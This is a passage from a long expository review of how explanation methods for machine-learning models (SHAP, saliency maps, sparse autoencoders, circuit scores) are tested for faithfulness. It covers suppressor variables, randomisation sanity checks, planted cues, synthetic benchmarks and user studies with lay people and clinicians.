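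Shuffling each column of the data independently before calculating the SHAP values makes the average also cover combinations of feature values that never occur. A feature is safe to discard if its average is then close to zero. A feature with a high average isn't necessarily needed, because it may matter only for the combinations that never occur.

### A feature that helps without being informative

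Some problems remain even when a model is simple. In work on suppressor variables, Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and others use an easy-to-read model with two inputs. The first, x1, is a signal plus noise, the second, x2, is the noise alone, and the output is x1 − x2. Suppose the signal and the noise are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability.

| Signal | Noise | x1 | x2 | Output, x1 − x2 |
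|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The model recovers the signal perfectly. Someone who saw only x1 would know the signal half the time and have to guess when x1 is 0, so they would be right 75% of the time. Someone who saw only x2 would always have to guess, and would be right 50% of the time. Features like x2, which improve a prediction without being predictive themselves, are called suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading.

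In the second row of the table, x1 is 0 and x2 is −1. Different methods explain the output of 1 as follows.

| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, filling in missing features regardless of the known ones | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, filling in missing features with values that occur alongside the known ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
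| Pattern (covariance between each feature and the output) | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP give all the credit to x2, which by itself carries no information about the signal. This attribution accurately describes the arithmetic, since the output is 0 − (−1).

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version with normally distributed noise. Gradients, LIME, counterfactuals, integrated gradients and both forms of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor when the noise in the two features is correlated. Keeping only the top-scoring features doesn't help, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Pattern and a few other methods that use the correlations in the data assign the suppressor exactly zero importance.

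Perturbation measures don't detect the problem either. Removing x2 makes the model less accurate, so an explanation that gives x2 a high score looks faithful.

### Whether the method failed

Haufe and colleagues argue that the method failed, because people use importance scores in ways that require important features to be statistically associated with the target. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease would waste time on a suppressor. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject a good model because age is highlighted. If a hiring model gives weight to sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature, and the score does not show which. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks on images, which a model may use as a shortcut or filter out.

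The other answer is that the reader misread a correct explanation. The method identified which inputs the function uses, and this function does use x2. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim only to identify the features a model uses. They also write that changing x2 in a very similar example would not affect the output. That is true if the noise itself changes, because x1 then changes too and the difference stays the same. But changing x2 alone does change the output.

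Pattern's score of zero can also mislead people. A developer who dropped x2 because of that score would cut the model's accuracy from 100% to at most 75%.

The second answer seems right about faithfulness to the model's behaviour. But readers are not solely to blame for the misreading. Haufe and colleagues quote the original LIME paper, which describes a doctor who uses highlighted symptoms to decide whether to trust a diagnosis of flu. A doctor told to use the scores that way will naturally take them for medical evidence.

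On an earlier dispute about the two forms of SHAP, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They found that one form worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. Neither form solves the suppressor problem, though, since even the one that accounts for correlations gives x2 half the credit in the example.

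The formulas cover only a linear model with two features. Suppressors in real data usually have some association with the target, and Wilming and colleagues concede that the correct score is then unclear. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions of Pattern for non-linear models have done better than existing methods on benchmarks.

### How often the failures occur

A counterexample shows that inferring a model's behaviour from its attribution scores isn't valid in general. It doesn't show how often the inference fails for the models people train, whose outputs may rarely curve in the way the proof requires.

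Bilodeau and colleagues looked for such failures in neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the importance scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds random noise, which Han and colleagues call C-LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

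The tests were somewhat unfair to SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues used the sign and size of a feature's score to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model where more income always raises the output, SHAP gives a below-average income a negative score, so this rule would wrongly predict that an applicant with that income would do better by earning less. The rule would do about as badly as guessing even on linear models, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The same problem may explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since no value is below the minimum.

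Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because other researchers use scores this way, so the experiment is fair evidence about a common practice but weaker evidence about how much information the scores contain. The image tests also treated single pixels as features, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that feature importance rankings were unstable across retrained models for 68% of 77 public data sets. Independent researchers have yet to confirm this figure. It measures instability, not how often explanations are unfaithful, because two retrained models may really use different features. Estimating how often explanations are unfaithful would require models whose important features are already known.

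## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody has a full record of what a real model relied on, but researchers can set up cases in which they know part of the answer. They can destroy what a model has learned, which should change its explanations. They can plant a cue in the training data that the model will almost certainly use, and a faithful heatmap should then mark that cue. They can also build the data or the model piece by piece and work out how much each piece matters.

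### Destroying what the model learned

A network stores everything it learns in its weights. If a method gives the same heatmap for a trained network and for one with random weights, the heatmap can't be showing anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this comparison into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and made heatmaps for a picture of a junco, a small bird. It then replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and made the heatmaps again. Next it randomised the block of layers below as well, and so on towards the input, until after 17 steps nothing the network had learned was left. At each step it measured how similar the new heatmaps were to the originals.

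When the network's weights were randomized, the heatmaps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the heatmaps from GradCAM and guided backpropagation together.

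With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed fairly similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, so a comparison that kept the signs showed no correlation. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are, so a heatmap of a white digit on a black background always has the shape of the digit.

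The heatmaps from guided backpropagation and its variants looked most like the output of an edge detector. For a very simple network, Adebayo and colleagues worked out why heatmaps show edges. The network slides a 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions gave a positive result. That pattern stays the same within an area of even colour and changes along an edge, so edges show up even if the filter is random. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

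The second test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. The gradient and GradCAM heatmaps changed a lot. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps changed too, but for a handwritten 0 they still marked most of the digit, so they would have seemed reasonable to someone who looked only at them.

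### Objections to the randomisation test

A faithful heatmap may stay the same when a network's weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may well respond to the digit too, so faithful heatmaps of the trained and random networks could look alike. The photographs used to train Inception v3 mostly show one object in the middle, which may cause the same problem.

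They therefore designed tasks in which the right heatmaps had to differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In a second task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso counted towards the label. Guided backpropagation marked the relevant object each time, and its heatmaps looked different from those for a random network.

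This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It is less reassuring for anyone using the method on ordinary photographs, where the heatmaps did stay the same. The evidence is also mostly example heatmaps.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two tests that gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network one layer at a time, do badly when researchers randomise the model. But both clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients when the team replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. The paper gives two reasons why the randomisation test might be at fault.

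The first is that noise scores well. Researchers often compare heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM), which includes the following factor, where A and B are matching patches of the two heatmaps:

(2·cov(A, B) + c) / (var(A) + var(B) + c)

If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about 0. Because the constant c is small, the whole factor is then close to 0 and the heatmaps count as very different. A method that ignored the model and output random numbers would therefore get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which may partly explain why the plain gradient does so well.

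The second is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after the randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network and found that its outputs were still strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have changed little.

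Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron with random weights, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. The chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is then at most about 3%, according to a formula that Binder and colleagues prove.

They conclude that the test should be pass or fail, and that nobody should rank the methods that pass. This seems right, although their argument relies on a blurring test that, as they acknowledge, has problems. Neither they nor Yona and Greenfeld dispute the basic idea that a heatmap isn't explaining the network if it doesn't change when the whole network is random, on images where it should. But passing proves little, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomisation tests as necessary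 but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one only as a complementary check.

Even whether a method passes or fails depends on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a heatmap built into an image classifier. After full randomisation, the heatmaps appeared to fail clearly on cosine similarity with the originals, at 0.963, but to pass on overlap between the top 10% of patches, at 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine is probably high because the scores are fairly even, as with SHAP on the wine data. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 on two networks, although the ranking of the pixels had changed a lot. Both methods score patches whose borders come from the image, so randomising the model doesn't move the borders.

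Dembinsky and colleagues also list versions of the procedure that randomise the model's layers from the input upwards or average explanations over noisy copies of the image. A paper that reports only that its method "passed the sanity checks" therefore omits most of what readers need to interpret the result.

### Planting a cue

Randomisation shows whether a heatmap changes, but not whether it marks the right thing. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created models with a known fault to test whether explanations could reveal it. They imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

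The team used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a cue to every training image of one class, such as the X-rays of children before puberty. The cue was a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that the model used the cue, they added it to images the model had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, they counted the model as relying on it. They also trained normal models, in which fewer than 10% of the images switched for every cue.

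For a model that relies on the tag, the correct heatmap of a tagged image marks only the tag. The table gives the average structural similarity between the correct and actual heatmaps of tagged images, where 1 means identical.

| Images and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, model relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
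| Hands, model ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, model relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, model ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods find the tag when the model relies on it, but they also tend to mark it when the model does not use it. On photographs of dogs, the gradient's heatmap resembles the tag more closely when the model does not use the tag than when it does. Guided backpropagation is the best at finding the tag but the worst for false alarms. This is to be expected, because the method follows edges and a text tag is full of them. None of the methods could reliably show that a model relied on the blurred background.

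The engineer may only have X-rays without the tag. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of clean images from models that relied on the tag and models that didn't. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. So the heatmaps from those other methods did differ, though two separately trained networks might differ this much anyway. They nevertheless conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. The numbers alone don't establish this, but it is surely correct in practice, because the engineer has no second model for comparison and a heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the image.

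They also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when the user thought to test for them, and it failed for the blur.

Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. The median rating for the faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with them, so participants who saw explanations were more cautious but did not clearly reject the model. When the team warned participants about possible cues, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

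*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure, meant to work for every type of explanation, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. The 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues used only images, although other researchers have planted cues in text and, for language models, hints in prompts. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations, so a good result on an accidental cue gives little assurance that the method would reveal a cue someone wants to hide.

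### Building the data

A planted tag gives a known right answer for only one region of an image. To score every part, researchers need data they have built themselves. In 2023, Hesse and colleagues built FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds. Each bird has parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and its class depends on the combination of parts. To measure how much the wings matter to a classifier, researchers remove them and record how far the output falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings resembles images the model was trained on, and the program that draws the bird can show exactly what was behind the wings.

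In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extend this to other types of data. They turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which reduces the 50 classes to 47 because some birds differed only in colour. They then convert each silhouette into a time series by tracing its outline and recording each point's distance from the centre. Removing the wings from the picture changes part of the series, so the importance of the wings can still be measured.

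For tabular data, they use three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is "yes" if

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

They train a network on these labels and define a feature's importance as the change in the network's output when the feature drops by one step.

In all three cases the answer key comes from the trained model, not from the rule that generated the labels. This is a strength because an explanation can be faithful even to an inaccurate model, such as the time-series classifier, which had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of only 0.63.

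The table gives the overlap between each method's scores and the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE covers random parts of the input and averages the effects, while DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a baseline. T-SHAP applies Shapley values to stretches of a time series, and LORE learns decision rules from similar inputs.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
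|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| T-SHAP (better of two versions) | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is reliably faithful and that the best choice depends on the type of data. But some of the differences may have other causes. KernelSHAP's result of 0.007 comes from treating each of up to 1,251 points in the series as a separate feature, and the team also suspects the small background dataset they used to save computing time.

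For silhouettes, the ranking of methods depends on the measure. LIME has the lowest overlap with the answer key, but it has by far the best score (0.932, against 0.500 for the gradient) on a test of whether important pixels outrank randomly chosen ones. LIME's patches separate the bird from the background but are bad at locating the part of the bird that matters.

The gradient's 0.980 on tabular data is less impressive than it looks. The key records what happens when a feature changes by 0.01, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT instead compared the input with a baseline of 0. Suppose x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.2. The next table shows how much each feature's term in the formula would fall. (The network's own outputs would differ, but the same conflict can arise.)

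| Change | Fall in the x₁ term | Fall in the x₂ term |
|---|---|---|
| Down by one step of 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.0037 |
| Down to 0 | 0.5 | 0.077 |

The answer key would rate x₂ as far more important than x₁, because the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, while a method with a baseline of 0 would do the reverse. As in the x² example, neither is a mistake, so the low scores partly reflect a difference in what the key and the method measure. The key for the bird parts favours leave-one-out methods, because it is also based on removing one part at a time.

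### From synthetic data to real models

We can't directly test whether success on synthetic data predicts success on real models without knowing the right explanations for the real models. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Guided backpropagation marked the right object in Yona and Greenfeld's artificial tasks and was the best at finding a planted tag, but on ordinary photographs it produced nearly the same heatmap for a random network as for a trained one. Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings of methods carried over poorly even between real image classifiers, so it would be surprising if they carried over well from synthetic silhouettes.

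Planted cues are also easier to find than many real ones. A tag, for example, is small, visible and in one place. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which probably affects the whole image in subtle ways. This makes the cue more like the blurred background, which the methods couldn't detect.

Failing a synthetic test is more informative than passing one, provided that the answer key marks what the method is designed to find. A method that can't find the important part of a cartoon bird gives users no reason to trust it on a tumour. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications. Planting a cue in real X-rays seems a reasonable compromise, because most of the image stays realistic and at least one part of the answer is known.

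### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The same tests can apply to explanations of a model's internals. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activity x in one layer of a model as a sum of features, each a direction d with a strength z:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The layer has many more directions than neurons, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. To score a label, they test whether a language model given only that label can distinguish real activations from false ones. A score of 0.5 matches random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

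In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The automated interpretability scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. Only a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared scored near chance.

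A random network still processes a given word the same way each time. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, which makes them easy to label correctly. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests something more abstract, but the label scores didn't reflect this difference. The labels for the random network may therefore be accurate. Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies here too, since a random network also computes something, and an explanation of that computation can be correct. A high score shows that a label fits a feature, but not that the model learned the feature in training.

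Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also ran a test on artificial activity in which every feature was known. Each example was the sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder and gave each the number of features to look for. When all features were equally common, three of the four types reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the data but found almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible.

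When some features were much rarer than others, as they seem to be in real models, TopK found 43% of the features and the other three autoencoders found 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Yet all four reproduced 71% of the variation. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Real features may not be random independent directions, though, and it is unclear whether that makes them easier or harder to find.

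The team then used two real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. This time they left the models unchanged and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. In one version the directions were random, in another the activation patterns were random, and in a third the directions could move only a limited distance from a random start.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
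|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying, because researchers usually treat successful interventions as better evidence than labels. But the third version, which seems to supply at least the reconstruction figure, is less random than it sounds, because its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, that leaves much room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can't show that sparse autoencoders find anything real, though they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing real. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new autoencoder also report scores for partly random ones.

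### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers usually keep the components in it, disable (or "ablate") the rest of the model and check whether the behaviour survives. Let m be how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. A common score is

(m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push the full model towards the wrong answer, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more faithful circuit.

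Ablating a component means replacing its activity with something else, such as zero, its average over many sentences, or its activity on a different sentence. Choosing the replacement poses the same problem as choosing baseline values, but inside the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that scores for circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. They argue that the choice of ablation changes the task the circuit has to perform.

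Suppose a circuit is meant to explain why a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the rest of the model is given the activity it had on the same question about Oakland, that activity still indicates that the answer should be a state capital, and the circuit only has to supply Texas. If the rest is set to zero, the circuit must also supply the information that the question is about capitals. The same circuit could therefore score well on the first test and badly on the second, even if nothing in it is wrong.

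Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons easier with *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores methods on the same four tasks and five models. One of the models was built to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check the components a method finds directly against that circuit. For the other models, they have to rely on ablation. The benchmark scores how well a circuit performs and how closely it matches the full model separately, which deals with the problem of scores above 1.

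A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the carried digit in a sum. A method that learns from labelled examples did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. Mueller and colleagues see the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress. Shared rules make scores comparable within the benchmark, but they don't determine which ablation is right for a given question.

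A circuit score also can't be compared with a heatmap score, even if both use the same formula. In the three-word film review, the model scored 0.9 with all the words, 0.85 with only the word "a" and 0.1 with none. The circuit formula gives the word "a" a score of (0.85 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.94. Suppose a circuit with 5% of the model's connections also scores 0.94. The word's score comes from removing the other words while the whole model runs, whereas the circuit's score comes from disabling 95% of the connections while keeping every word. A model could rely on a single word but need most of its connections to process it, or it could use every word but need only a small circuit. If the circuit had scored 0.8 instead, that wouldn't be a reason to prefer the heatmap.

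## Experiments with people

Tests with a known answer can show that a heatmap marks the right part of an image, but only experiments with people can show whether anyone can use the heatmap. Researchers measure very different things in these experiments. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) surveys 97 user studies and groups them by what they measured. Four outcomes matter most for comparing explanations.

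### Four outcomes

Experiments can most easily measure whether people like an explanation. Participants rate how clear, convincing or satisfying it is, which is close to the definition of plausibility.

Researchers can also check whether an explanation matches the words or pixels that people mark as relevant, which again measures plausibility. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes an informal version, in which researchers defend their method by showing an example that fits human understanding. One example is a heatmap of the phrase "used to be my favorite" from an online review. People read this as a complaint containing a compliment, so a heatmap with the same pattern looks right to them, but the model may have reached "negative" in some other way. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this mistake confirmation bias.

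A third outcome is whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour, which is indirect evidence of whether the explanation is faithful to that behaviour. If people who rely on an explanation keep predicting the model correctly on new inputs, the explanation probably contains something true about the model. If they predict badly, the explanation may be false, or it may be true but hard to follow.

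Experiments can also measure whether explanations help people make better decisions. Hospitals and lenders presumably care most about this, but better decisions are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random words when the classifier is right, which would improve people's decisions without explaining how the classifier reached its answer.

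### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Thirty-two undergraduates, who had all taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers across 39 tests. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

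The study compared five explanation methods. LIME gave importance scores to parts of the input. Anchor gave a rule, such as that the output is almost certain when a particular word is present. Decision Boundary showed a series of edits to the input that would change the output, and Prototype showed the typical example most similar to the input. Composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They studied the same 16 again with explanations, then made their predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

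Tests that ask people to predict a model's output are easy to get wrong. LIME's explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so it reveals the answer if participants have to predict the output for that same input. If the model is usually right, people can also score well by answering the question themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on different inputs from those explained, and chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time.

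The table gives the change in participants' accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points. It groups the same answers first by data and then by test. Bold marks the changes that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
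| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Before seeing the explanations, people averaged between 63% and 71% accuracy, depending on the grouping. Only two of the 20 changes are significant, and chance alone would produce about one if no explanation helped. The changes are also uncertain by roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the other methods may help too. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason.

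Nobody repeated the test without explanations, so practice could have raised the second score. Any such effect was probably small, because the score changes in the forward test average close to zero.

One of their examples shows how a true explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. The model classified a review as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. When that word was replaced with "teary" and two other changes were made, the model classified the review as negative. Participants couldn't have predicted this from Anchor's rule, which covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet". They needed to know whether the word was necessary for a positive result, but the rule meant only that it was sufficient. A low score on a simulation test therefore doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful.

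Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. LIME and Composite had the highest average ratings on both data sets, although Composite produced no clear improvement on either. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. This range is consistent with a weak relation, but the ratings were not a usable way to pick out the helpful explanations.

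### Noticing when a model is wrong

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw its formula, which adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions almost always made the same predictions. The formula was a faithful explanation because it was the model itself.

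In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. On typical apartments, though, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds the same amount for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced this apartment. People who saw the formula corrected this error less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

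In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model, and the formula no longer made a significant difference. The team suspected that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so the fourth experiment warned some participants about it. People who saw the formula without the warning again did worse than the others, but those who also saw the warning did about as well.

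Distraction is a plausible explanation, but the team also considered whether guessing the model's prediction had influenced participants' own predictions. In the first two experiments, participants made this guess just before giving their own prediction, and the model's prediction was too high, so a good guess would have been too high as well. The fourth experiment left out this step and the effect remained, so the guess can't have been the whole cause.

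The participants were lay people working with one simple kind of model. But the result casts some doubt on the expectation that good explanations lead to good oversight, because this explanation was completely accurate and helped people predict the model.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test in medicine. The study randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each participant saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. Participants assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps.

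According to the University of Michigan, where the team worked, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
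|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A reduction at the upper end of that interval would undo more than half the harm, so a useful effect remains possible, but the experiment provides little evidence of one.

These heatmaps resemble the one that correctly marks the branch instead of the bird. They seem to have shown the model's fault accurately, but clinicians still followed the model. Sarah Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation communicates. A heatmap over the collarbones and spine shows which areas affected the output, but not that the model was estimating age. The clinician has to work that out while making a diagnosis.

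Other medical experiments have produced mixed results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites work by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heatmaps than with an unexplained system. The paper argues that such explanations can help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones even without reproducing the model's reasoning. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

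The results are compatible. Heatmaps may well help a little, and sometimes more, when the model is mostly right. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect people from a model that is systematically wrong, which is much harder and is what regulators had hoped heatmaps would do.

### Confidence without accuracy

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what replaces a missing feature. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases involving credit, income, maternal health or card fraud, and decided whether each was a risk. They saw the model's score and usually a chart of the four most important features, with short reasons in words. For comparison, some cases had no explanation.

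The next table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same odds as without an explanation, while for clarity it means the average across explanations. The table also gives each version's deletion score (lower is better) and insertion score (higher is better), which here measure how the model's uncertainty changes as features are removed or restored.

| What replaces a missing feature | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
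|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The feature's average | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| A random value from a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values from real cases, drawn together | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Values from real cases, drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
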